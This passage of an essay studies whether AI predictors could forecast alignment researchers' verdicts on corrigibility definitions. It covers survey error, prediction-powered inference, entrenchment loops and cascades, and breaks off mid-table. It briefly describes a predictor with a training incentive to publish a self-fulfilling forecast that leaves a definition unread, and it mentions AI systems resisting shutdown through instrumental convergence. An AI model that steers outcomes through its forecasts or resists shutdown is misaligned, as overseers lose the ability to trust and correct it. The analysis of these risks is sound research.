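Small panels give noisy results. If 60% of a large field would endorse a definition, the share in a random panel of 15 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 15), or about 13 percentage points. About one such panel in twenty would show a share below 35% or above 85%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take a panel of 96. This sampling error matters only when the panel is meant to represent a larger group. If the question is only what those 15 people think, and all of them answer, a forecast can't improve on the survey.

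The formula also assumes that the panel is a random sample from a field with known boundaries, and none of the organisers in the table drew one that way. A commenter on CaML's results estimated that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and doubted that close to half of core alignment researchers work on non-human wellbeing or astronomical suffering. CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way. A critic of the summit survey thought its guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed five groups with different outlooks, including the people around MIRI, where much of the work on corrigibility began. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited specialists in AI safety and ethics through one conference and the researchers'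 professional networks, and ended up with too few people from industry.

A survey about a definition of corrigibility would face the same choice. People who have published on corrigibility know the objections, but there are few of them and several have proposed definitions of their own. A wider group of machine learning researchers would have less stake in the answer but would also know less about the subject. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with many different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and it is the main reason to expect an AI system to resist shutdown.

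With a predictor, we still have to choose who counts as an expert, but we can easily try several answers. The predictor can forecast the verdicts of corrigibility specialists, of alignment researchers in general and of conference authors. If all three forecasts are near 0.9, the choice hardly matters for that definition.

### What forecasts change, and what they lose

Surveys take a long time. O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts about their questions in October 2024, opened the survey in December, closed it in March 2025 and published in May. Berg and colleagues offered to donate $40 to charity per eligible respondent and gave only about $3,700 in total, but they still needed researchers' time. A predictor could forecast the answers to the same questions within minutes.

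Forecasting saves researchers more time when the questions are long. CaML told voters that its 15 polls would take less than five minutes, or under 20 seconds each. That may be enough time to give an opinion on s-risks, but not to read a formal definition of corrigibility and look for a counterexample. The LMCA raters needed several minutes even for a short argument and critique. O'Brien and colleagues let respondents choose areas they knew, and the average respondent rated about five of the 105 areas. With 500 candidate definitions, a team could forecast researchers' verdicts on all of them, then ask researchers about the ten that look most promising or most divisive.

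A predictor could also help identify vague wording. Before posting the statement about animal suffering, CaML could have obtained forecasts for several versions of it. If the forecast had changed from 20% to 70% when "will not persist" became "will fall by more than 99%", CaML would have known that the wording needed work. Vague questions probably also make forecasts worse, since the predictor has to guess how people will read them.

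People may also answer less candidly when colleagues can work out who said what. CaML listed its 14 panellists by name and plotted their individual votes without names, so someone who knows the panellists could probably match a few votes to names. A researcher in such a survey might hesitate to call a close collaborator's definition inadequate. A forecast of the researcher's answer doesn't require them to risk that friendship. But the predictor learns about researchers mostly from what they publish, where they have at least as much reason to be tactful.

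Non-response is a bigger problem than candour. In the surveys by Field and by O'Brien and colleagues, about 90% of the people invited did not answer. If 60% of respondents endorse a definition but only 40% of the others would, the share among everyone invited is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42%, and the usual margin of error does not account for the difference. A predictor can forecast an answer for each non-respondent, but nobody can score those forecasts unless some non-respondents eventually answer. A survey team might therefore choose 20 of them at random and pay them well to answer.

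A bare probability doesn't include the reasons behind it. The comments on CaML's polls showed why people disagreed about "neglected", which the numbers alone could not have done. More importantly, a researcher answering a question about a definition may find a counterexample that nobody had thought of, as Harms did with his own formula. A forecast that 70% of researchers would endorse the formula would not have prompted anyone to look for one. A predictor that also returns the objections it expects, as LawZero intends, would supply some of these reasons and counterexamples, but only those it can anticipate.

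Surveys also differ in how much reasoning they collect. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is one of the more open-ended ones, drawing on 17 interviews with AI safety researchers. Not every topic came up in every interview, so when it reports that five respondents held a view, at least five did, and the share of the field that holds it can't be inferred. The interviews were between one month and a year old when the results appeared, and some participants may have changed their minds.

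### How well models have imitated panels so far

Nearly all the evidence comes from other fields. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a survey of specialists. It surveyed six professionals who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. It then gave six language models each professional's background and had them answer as that person ten times. The models' answers agreed little with the professionals' answers. The professionals often contradicted one another, while the models tended to give moderate answers that matched generic best practice.

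In another part of the study, models had to reproduce the results of an annual industry survey for the years 2017 to 2025. Their answers barely changed from year to year and didn't follow the changes in the real results. Giarimpampa and colleagues concluded that such simulations are useful for piloting a questionnaire, but not for replacing experts. But six professionals are a very small sample, and the models, which included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, are well behind the best current ones. Giarimpampa and colleagues also didn't prompt the models to reason step by step.

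*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) also found too little disagreement among simulated respondents. It compares a long-running survey of chief financial officers with a simulated panel over 93 quarters. The officers rated their optimism from 0 to 100. Within a typical quarter, the standard deviation was 16.5 points for the real officers and 12.3 for the simulated ones, about 25% less. A predictor with the same fault would overstate consensus among alignment researchers, and how much respondents agree is often what people most want to learn from a survey.

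In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model answer as each participant in an earlier survey on scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. More than 500 physicists and philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist" and "Our best physical theories are true or approximately true." On average, the simulated views differed from the real ones by only a few percent, though they leaned slightly less towards realism.

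This is the most encouraging result for verdict forecasts, since philosophers have argued about realism for a century without agreeing on how to settle it. But an average can be right while most individual answers are wrong, and the human results were already public, so the model may have seen them in training. The simulated participants also held more consistent views than the real ones. A researcher may find the manipulation objection to the toy definition of corrigibility convincing and still vote that the definition is adequate, and a predictor that made everyone consistent would miss that vote.

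An accurate simulation may still rely on superficial cues such as similar wording. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares three language models with two simple methods that predict a person's answer to a new question from the known answers to similarly worded ones. The language models usually did better, but on one dataset the simple methods matched them when only about 20% of the answers were known. Likewise, a predictor might notice that a new definition is worded like one a researcher rejected before, and forecast on that basis alone that she will reject it.

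### How well researchers predict one another

Another easy alternative to a survey is to ask a few researchers what their colleagues think. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues tested this in May and June 2022 by asking researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for their own views and for a prediction of how everyone else would answer.

Respondents often misjudged their colleagues' views. They greatly overestimated how many believed that benchmarks are useful and that scaling up models could solve real-world problems, and they underestimated how many valued linguistic structure and interdisciplinary work. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether language models understand language.

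Berg and colleagues did the same with alignment researchers. Each respondent rated statements beginning "I think" and later the same statements beginning "I think the alignment community believes". Respondents predicted the relative popularity of research directions very well. But they wrongly expected their colleagues to predict AGI within five years and to see work on AI capabilities as incompatible with work on alignment. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over traits such as a strong work ethic.

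One possible explanation is that researchers see every day which projects attract people and money, but infer their colleagues' beliefs from those who write the most. People with unusual or alarming views probably write more about them than people without. If so, a predictor that learns from researchers' public writing would make the same mistakes, and agreement between its forecasts and researchers' impressions would be weak evidence that either is right. If researchers misjudge their colleagues, an inaccurate forecast could also still be better than asking them what their colleagues believe.

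### Combining a small survey with forecasts

A survey team doesn't have to choose between asking 15 people and trusting a predictor. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a few real answers with many predicted ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to surveys in which language models simulate most of the respondents. The estimator, in the form that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives, is:

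estimate = (mean forecast for the N people nobody surveyed) + (mean of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n people surveyed)

Here Yᵢ is 1 if researcher i endorses the definition and 0 if not, and fᵢ is the forecast probability that they do. The second part corrects the first by how far the forecasts were off for the people who answered.

Suppose a predictor gives 185 researchers an average probability of 0.70 of endorsing a definition. A survey team asks 15 others, whose average forecast was 0.72, and nine of them (0.60) endorse it. The forecasts for those 15 were 0.12 too high on average, so subtracting that error from 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.58 for the field.

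As *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) explains, averaging an unlimited number of forecasts without the correction eliminates sampling error but leaves the full bias. If the predictor overestimates support by 12 points, adding forecasts for a thousand more researchers will not reduce that overestimate.

The correction can add noise when the forecasts are poor. Suppose the forecasts vary from person to person as much as the answers do, but their correlation with the answers is only 0.3. The forecast errors then vary more than the answers, so 15 answers with the correction are worth about 11 without it. Multiplying every forecast by a weight λ addresses this. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain survey result, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the forecasts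 are biased. In the simulations in *PPI++* (2023), tuning the weight to the data made the method nearly equivalent to the plain survey when the forecasts were noisy.

The best λ depends on r, the correlation between individual forecasts and individual answers. With the best λ and forecasts for a very large number of people, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r², so n answers give as much precision as n / (1 − r²) answers would without forecasts. The table shows the effect for a panel of 15 and a true share of 60%.

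| Correlation r | 15 answers are worth about | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12.6 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 0.7 | 29 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 5.5 |

So with a correlation of 0.7, forecasts would roughly double the value of the survey. A correlation of 0.3 would add a single respondent.

The correlations that Epoch AI reports for LMCA can't be used as r. They are calculated across arguments, while r is calculated across people and measures whether a predictor can tell which researchers will say yes to a single definition. A model with a near-perfect LMCA score would have an r of zero if it gave every researcher the same probability of 0.6. The method would gain nothing from that model, even if its forecast of the overall share were exactly right.

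An r of 0.7 is hard to reach. If 60% of the field endorses a definition, a well-calibrated predictor would have to give, for example, half of the researchers a 0.94 probability of endorsing it and the other half 0.26. Most alignment researchers have published little, so r seems likely to be well below 0.7 for most questions, though nobody has measured it.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a further difficulty with small surveys. The best λ depends on how forecasts and answers vary together, and the team has to estimate that from the same 15 answers it uses to estimate the share. With so few answers, the estimated λ may be badly off. The team could instead set λ in advance using earlier questions, but the predictor may be more or less accurate on the new one.

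The method also assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the group the estimate describes, and that the predictor did not train on their answers. When only 10% of invited researchers respond, the correction measures the predictor's errors on the kind of researcher who answers surveys. If the forecasts were 12 points too high for respondents but accurate for everyone else, the correction would push the estimate for the rest nearly 12 points too low.

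### A fair test

A test would show whether verdict forecasts are worth using on questions such as "Is this definition adequate?" The organisers would choose the definitions and the exact wording, with separate questions for the formal, conceptual and normative readings of "adequate". Some of the definitions should be new, so that the predictor can't look up what researchers have written about them. The organisers would also need a rule for who counts as an alignment researcher, and would draw, say, 75 people at random from everyone who meets it.

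Before anyone answers, the forecasters would fix the model, the prompt and the number of runs. They would also give a third party their probability for each person and each question, along with a forecast of the overall share. The respondents must not see the forecasts, which might influence them. Each respondent would give their own view, then estimate the share of colleagues who would agree. A third party has to keep the key that links answers to names, because in a fully anonymous survey, such as the one by O'Brien and colleagues, nobody could match forecasts with answers, and r would remain unknown.

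The organisers would then pick 15 of the 75 respondents at random to act as the small survey, and use the other 60 as the target. On every question, they would compare the target share with:

- the predictor's forecast of the share;
- the share among the 15;
- the average of the 15 people's estimates of what their colleagues think;
- a simple text-similarity method, like those in *LLMs as survey respondents*;
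- the prediction-powered estimate that combines the 15 answers with the forecasts.

The squared difference from the target is a suitable score. When the true share is 60%, a survey of 15 researchers has an expected squared error of 0.016 from its own sampling. The target, which comes from 60 people, adds another 0.004 of noise for every method. The predictor therefore beats the small survey if its typical error is less than about 13 points. When 90% of researchers agree, that threshold falls to about 8 points, because small surveys are more accurate when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Forecasts are therefore most likely to be useful on divisive questions.

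With 30 questions at 10 minutes each, the test would take each respondent five hours and the whole group 375 hours. That is a lot to ask of a small field, and it could be one reason there seems to be no published test of this kind on alignment researchers.

Existing data allow only a partial substitute. Berg and colleagues released their raw answers, including the researchers' predictions about their colleagues, so anyone can check whether a model would have predicted the answers better than the researchers. But the data have been online since 2024, so current models may have trained on them. The data are also anonymous and contain no questions about whether a definition is adequate. CaML's results are recent enough that a model with an earlier training cutoff could not have trained on them. But CaML had only 14 panellists, so sampling error alone is about 13 points. A model that missed by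 more than that might have misjudged the researchers or only misinterpreted the word "neglected".

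## Would forecasts of expert opinion entrench the current paradigms?

If a predictor passed that test and forecast alignment researchers' verdicts better than a survey of 15 people did, funders and research managers would have good reason to use it. But it could be accurate every year and still cause entrenchment, making the field's current assumptions harder to displace over time.

### How the loop would work

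The predictor learns what researchers think from what they have written. Most of that writing comes from people who work within the dominant approaches, and it reflects their standards for what counts as a good question or a convincing answer. When someone proposes an idea from outside those approaches, the predictor has little writing by people who share the idea's assumptions. It therefore forecasts how researchers in the dominant approaches would judge the idea, and they will often be unimpressed. This may be an accurate forecast of the panel's verdict.

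Suppose a predictor forecasts that few alignment researchers would endorse an idea from outside the current paradigms, and people act on the forecast. A funder turns down a proposal to develop the idea, a research manager hires someone else, and a doctoral student with forty papers to read skips the ones with low forecasts. The researcher who proposed the idea moves on to another subject. Two years later, developers train a new predictor on more recent writing, in which less outside work appears and fewer people defend it, so the forecasts for outside ideas fall further.

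Suppose outside ideas make up 10% of the proposals in a field. Everyone screens proposals by forecast, and 30% of outside ideas pass, compared with 60% of the others. Out of 100 proposals, 3 of the 10 outside ones pass and 54 of the other 90, so outside ideas are now 3 of 57, or about 5%. If the next round of proposals has the same mix as the work that passed, and the pass rates stay fixed, a second screening reduces the outside share to about 3%. If the second predictor had so little data on outside work that it passed only 20% of it, the share would fall below 2%.

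Even mild hostility can produce such a large difference in pass rates. When an endorsement takes seven yes votes out of ten, an idea that each member has a 60% chance of supporting passes 38% of the time, as with the ban on causing shutdown. An idea with a 50% chance passes only 17% of the time. Applying a cutoff to the forecasts widens the gap. A funder who supported only ideas with a forecast above 0.3 would support every idea of the first kind and none of the second, although a real panel would have endorsed 17% of the second.

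Outside ideas may be worse on average, and if they are, a good filter should reduce their share. In an experimental science, results eventually show whether the filter was good, as they did with the luminiferous aether. No experiment will show whether a filter favored the right definition of corrigibility, so the field has to rely on critics who think differently, and the loop reduces their number.

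Rewriting claims as communication acts would help more with answering a question directly than with forecasting researchers' verdict on it, because a forecast of what people will say should follow the majority.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A prediction is performative when making it changes the thing it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that several fields have discovered this separately. Sociologists call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, and some economists call it reflexivity.

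Suppose researchers read a new definition only if its forecast is at least 0.5. The panel has a 70% chance of endorsing the definition if they read it and a 20% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2 would then both be correct.

In cases like this, a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for its influence may have an incentive to use it. Training that rewarded the predictor for a low Brier score on its published forecasts would favour the forecast of 0.2, which leaves the definition unread. Its expected score would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7.

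LawZero's remedy draws on earlier work on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. During training, the predictor would answer only questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?", for different values of q. In the example, the right answer is 0.2 for every q below 0.5 and 0.7 otherwise. Each question fixes the output, so the predictor gains nothing by preferring one outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. One difficulty is that people see only what happened after the forecast that someone published.

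Someone must also decide which of the two correct forecasts to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the prediction that commits least about the future. Here that would presumably be 0.7, which is closer to even odds, and people would read the definition. If the two correct forecasts were 0.3 and 0.9, the same rule would pick 0.3 and nobody would read it. Neither choice would depend on the definition's merits. Publishing both conditional answers would be more useful, because a funder could then see that the definition's prospects depend on whether anyone reads it.

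The remedy removes an incentive from training, but funders, managers and students would still act on the forecasts, so a predictor not trained to influence the outcome would drive the loop just as well. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't break the loop either, because to forecast current opinion, developers would have to train later versions on newer writing, including essays by people who had read the earlier forecasts. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to dangers from the predictor's own misalignment, setting aside honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, but entrenchment can happen without any of the three.

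### What happened when leading scientists died

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

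After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had fully offset the decrease. The newcomers published about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations, while their output of rarely cited papers hardly changed. Most came from other fields and had not been the star's rivals.

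Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. The stars had not kept them away by controlling money, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that newcomers were slower to enter where the star's collaborators controlled access to funding or journals, or where the subfield had settled on a narrow set of ideas.

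A published forecast could deter people in the same way. Someone from another field now has only a vague sense that established researchers will dislike an idea. A forecast of 0.05 would replace that vague sense with a precise estimate before they had written anything. The predictor would also keep learning from leading researchers' papers after they retire or die, unless its developers designed it to account for dates. The Scientist AI's communication acts are dated, so it could in principle learn that opinions had changed.

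Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently. The newcomers in their study mostly brought newer ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's usual problems, and did not overturn what the field believed. The study is therefore good evidence that an established figure can keep newcomers out, but weaker evidence about how a field abandons a paradigm.

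### Whether AI tools already narrow research

No study in this area measures the effect of forecasts of expert opinion. Several measure what happens when scientists use other AI tools, which also learn from existing data and writing.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million natural-science papers and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and found that AI papers covered 4.63% less of that space than the others. Papers citing the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, so they tended to gather around a popular result without building on each other. Individual scientists gained, however, since those who used AI published about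 three times as many papers as those who didn't.

The narrowing seemed to happen mainly because AI tools work best where data are plentiful. Conceptual alignment research has little such data, but AI tools might similarly work best on topics with a lot of published argument. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, covered mostly the decades before large language models, and do not claim to have established cause and effect.

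Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more favourable result from over a million papers. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. AI papers were between 5.5 and 10.2 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth. The two results are compatible because a field can produce more novel papers and still cover less ground if those papers cluster on the same problems. Work that used existing AI models as tools scored well mainly for combining known elements in new ways, and less well for introducing new terms, which a new paradigm usually needs.

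The closest evidence on a feedback loop through funding comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, by Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026). They used confidential grant proposals from two large US universities and public records of all awards by the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated from each abstract's wording how much a language model had contributed, then measured how much the abstract differed from work the same agency had funded the year before.

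Proposals with more language-model involvement were closer to recently funded work. Moving from low to high involvement lowered a project's distinctiveness rank by about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and about 4 at the NIH. These comparisons are between proposals by the same investigator, so the result isn't just conventional scientists using language models more. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' distance from funded work barely changed, which suggests that the ideas, and not only the prose, had moved closer to funded work.

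High involvement was also associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF. So at the NIH, proposals that resembled past successes more closely were also funded more often. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, asked in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) whether "tomorrow's scientific portfolio becomes less adventurous" as a result. These are correlations over a few years, and Qian and colleagues did not test whether later models learned from the newly funded work and moved proposals even closer to past successes.

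Writers may also adapt their work to an automated judge. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewrote 60 papers to get better reviews from an AI, and the abstracts and introductions became 6.5% more similar to one another. An alignment researcher with access to verdict forecasts could similarly revise a definition until its forecast rose. The revisions might improve the definition or only remove whatever made it unusual.

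### Trusting a summary of your own opinions

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of people and an AI system learning from each other. Each person makes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People then update on the report as if it were independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs. They therefore count those beliefs twice and become overconfident. The system learns from their inflated confidence, so its next report is more confident still.

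Whether the group ends up with the truth depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the system's report. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1

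and that above this threshold it is certain not to. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 on each side are exactly at the threshold. In a field of 200 researchers, if the system gave each of them a weight of 0.1, it would be enough for the researchers to give its reports a weight slightly above 0.05.

The model leaves out a lot, including conversations between people and their ability to learn to discount the report. Qiu and colleagues also note that as a group grows, people tend to trust a summary of its opinions less per member. But the mechanism fits an ordinary chatbot quite well, because users rarely know whose opinions shaped its answer. A verdict forecast has the advantage of being labeled as a forecast of the researchers' own opinions, so a careful reader knows that it adds no independent evidence about the definition.

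Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 of people's conversations with OpenAI models over about a year and measured the variety of concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users, but the trend among GPT-3.5 users was unclear. The trend in variety usually turned down when OpenAI updated a model, as we would expect from the loop if the update had learned from users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and ask for randomised experiments.

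### What uniform advice does to a field

Less variety does no harm if everyone is converging on a good answer. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used simulations to study when convergence helps. Each of 100 simulated researchers had a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision could depend on others. Researchers could experiment, copy a successful neighbour, or consult an AI system that advised on ten of the decisions.

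In one version, the system advised everyone to copy the ten decisions of the currently most successful researcher. This reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. The advice still helped when those ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and researchers consulted the system only moderately often. When the two sets of decisions depended on each other, the advice was useless or, with heavy use, harmful. Groups of more capable researchers often gained at first but ended up worse off than groups without AI, because they settled too early on a mediocre strategy.

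Choosing at random among the top tenth of strategies helped only when the two halves were nearly independent. Advice tailored to each researcher's own strategy worked much better. This version of the system identified the one change that would most improve that strategy, and it preserved variety when researchers used it in moderation.

A single forecast that the panel will reject a definition resembles the uniform advice, because everyone sees the same number regardless of their approach. The parts of a definition of corrigibility are also rarely independent, since a clause against manipulation may change what a clause about shutdown requires. A predictor could come closer to the tailored advice by identifying the objection that most weakens an author's definition on her own assumptions. But the simulated adviser always knew which change would be an improvement, and nobody knows that for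 a conceptual question.

### How concentrated is alignment research?

The loop is more dangerous in a field where a few approaches or employers already dominate. To find out whether alignment is such a field, someone would have to count its researchers, papers and money by approach and by employer. Economists summarise such counts as an effective number of competitors, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Eight equally popular approaches would score 8. If one approach had 65% of the researchers and the other seven had 5% each, the score would be about 2.3.

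Existing surveys give only hints, such as the low enthusiasm for theoretical work that Berg and colleagues found. Fewer than twenty people proposed or are the main critics of the 2015 conditions, POST and the singular target, and at least four of them have worked at MIRI. A predictor that learned how to judge arguments from LMCA would learn mostly from Emery Cooper's ratings. However, a critic of the summit survey listed several groups with different outlooks, so alignment may have several competing paradigms rather than a single dominant one.

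Employers decide who gets paid to do alignment research. If three or four organisations employed most alignment researchers and all used the same predictor to choose projects, a researcher whose unconventional idea scored poorly would have few other places to get paid to work on it.

Concentration also makes the panel less likely to include researchers who work on outside approaches. If they make up 10% of the field, a random panel of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them. If their share falls to about 5% and then about 3%, as in the example, that chance rises to about 58% and then 76%. Choosing panel members by approach would avoid this, but the organisers would then have to decide which approaches to include.

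### What the forecasts would replace

Surveys, peer review and grant panels also favour familiar ideas, and Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders were avoiding some fields long before language models were available. Berg and colleagues showed that researchers already know which directions are popular. So the harm from forecasts is only whatever entrenchment they add.

If human reviewers pass 40% of outside ideas and 60% of the others, the share of outside ideas falls even without a predictor, though more slowly. The table compares this case with three ways of using forecasts, each with the 30% and 60% pass rates from the earlier example.

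| How proposals get through | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Forecasts | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Forecasts, with 20% of places drawn by lottery | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Forecasts, with 5% of places reserved for outside ideas | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A lottery only slows the decline of outside ideas, because they become rarer in the pool it draws from. Reserving one place in twenty for them keeps their share constant. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends funding a diversity of methods for a similar reason, but notes that selecting for novelty requires some agreement about what is novel. The people who decide which ideas count as outside ones may well work within the dominant approaches.

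Human panels also have the advantage of making different mistakes from one another. If an idea has a 17% chance with each panel and its author can try ten panels that judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 85%. Real panels share many opinions, so the true figure is lower. But if all ten use the same forecast with the same cutoff, the author effectively gets one attempt.

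Users can also ask the predictor about minority support for an idea. Suppose each member of a ten-person panel has an independent 30% chance of endorsing a particular idea. There is about a 1% chance that at least seven will endorse it, but a 62% chance that at least three will. A funder looking for neglected work could ask for the second probability, or ask which researchers would defend the idea and why. These forecasts protect ideas that already have a few supporters, but not ideas that no one on the panel would yet defend, and some new paradigms start that way.

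Another option is to ask which current consensus is most likely to have changed in five years. This is still a forecast of recorded opinions, so people can eventually score it. Developers could test a predictor on past reversals by training it only on writing from before they happened. Harms's rejection of his own formula shows how hard such reversals are to predict. This forecast would also influence the opinions it predicts, but usefully, because researchers who saw that a consensus had a 30% chance of collapsing might look for the reason.

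## What happens when researchers' judgments depend on one another or on the forecast?

When 50 alignment researchers endorse a definition of corrigibility, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it separately. Many of them had the same teachers, read the same forums and work for the same few employers, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Herding, in which researchers follow one another's judgments, makes this worse, and 50 opinions can then provide only as much information as three or four independent ones.

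### How many independent judgments a panel contains

Suppose each researcher's estimate of a definition's quality contains an error, that the errors all have the same variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average of n estimates is:

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) r)

With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the n researchers are worth only this many independent ones:

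effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Fifty researchers whose judgments correlate at r = 0.3 count as 50/15.7, or about three, independent researchers. A thousand would count as barely more, because the effective number never exceeds 1/r. Ten researchers with r = 0.05 count as almost seven, so a survey team learns more from ten people with different backgrounds than from fifty in the same circle.

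In the formula, r is the correlation between researchers' errors. This is different from how often they agree, because two researchers who both get the answer right agree without sharing an error. As with the panel's endorsement rates, a team could measure r only on formal questions and would have to hope that it carries over to conceptual ones.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, studied a field where outcomes are known, asking 15 experts which of two versions of a web page had won a real test with users. The experts agreed with one another moderately often (κ = 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they did no better than chance at picking winners. Dooskin calculates that the 15 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. This is a preprint from a company that sells such predictions, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

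A unanimous vote can be even weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the formula describes averages. Suppose again that a user gives a definition D a 0.2 chance of being adequate, and that each researcher endorses 80% of adequate definitions and 30% of inadequate ones. If ten researchers judge independently and all endorse D, the probability that it is adequate rises above 0.999. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten took their view from one influential essay, whose author judges no better than they do, and that otherwise they judged independently. The correlation between any two of them is still only 0.3, but ten endorsements now raise the probability to just 0.47, slightly above the 0.40 that one endorsement would justify. Ten independent researchers would seldom all agree, so their agreement suggests that they took their view from the essay.

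### How a cascade starts

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how people who watch one another can rationally copy each other and all settle on the wrong answer. An information cascade begins when someone has good reason to take the same action whatever their own evidence suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the three decades of work that followed.

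Suppose researchers vote one after another on whether D is adequate, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each researcher has a private impression that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them.

The first researcher votes according to her impression. If the second has the same impression, he votes the same way. If he has the opposite one, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume he votes according to his own. If the first two votes agree, the third researcher knows of two impressions on one side and at most one, her own, on the other, so she votes with them whatever her impression is. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing new from her vote. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two votes disagree, they cancel out, and the process starts again with the third researcher.

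Any two researchers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so a pair that agrees and starts a cascade is wrong one time in five. If fifteen researchers voted independently, the majority would be wrong only about 9% of the time, and with 101 researchers it would almost never be wrong. A cascade of 101 researchers is still wrong one time in five because it depends only on the two impressions that started it.

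The exact figure depends on how people break ties. If the second researcher tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced, the third can't be sure that the second's vote reflects his impression. She follows anyway, and the cascade is wrong two times in seven.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are fragile because everyone in a cascade knows it rests on little evidence. A single published counterexample to D could end one. They also show that if people could see each other's impressions and not just their actions, a large group would almost surely reach the right answer. Alignment researchers often publish their arguments, as Thornley and Wentworth did over incomplete preferences. The cascade model fits better when people see only conclusions, as in a poll that displays its running total.

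### A forecast published before anyone votes

A forecast can start the cascade before any researcher has judged the question. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds to the 1992 model one AI signal that everyone sees. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private impression, everyone follows it, including the first person to judge. If it is less accurate, the first few people can still act on their own impressions.

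Suppose the forecast points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each researcher's impression is right 67% of the time. For a researcher who disagrees with the forecast, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of its answer based on the forecast and 2 to 1 against it based on her impression. These combine to 7 to 6 in favour, so she votes with the forecast. Every researcher therefore votes with the forecast whatever her own impression, and the group is wrong 30% of the time, which is more often than it would be without the forecast. The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy under the same assumptions.

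| What researchers see before they vote | Chance that the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority of 15) | 9% |
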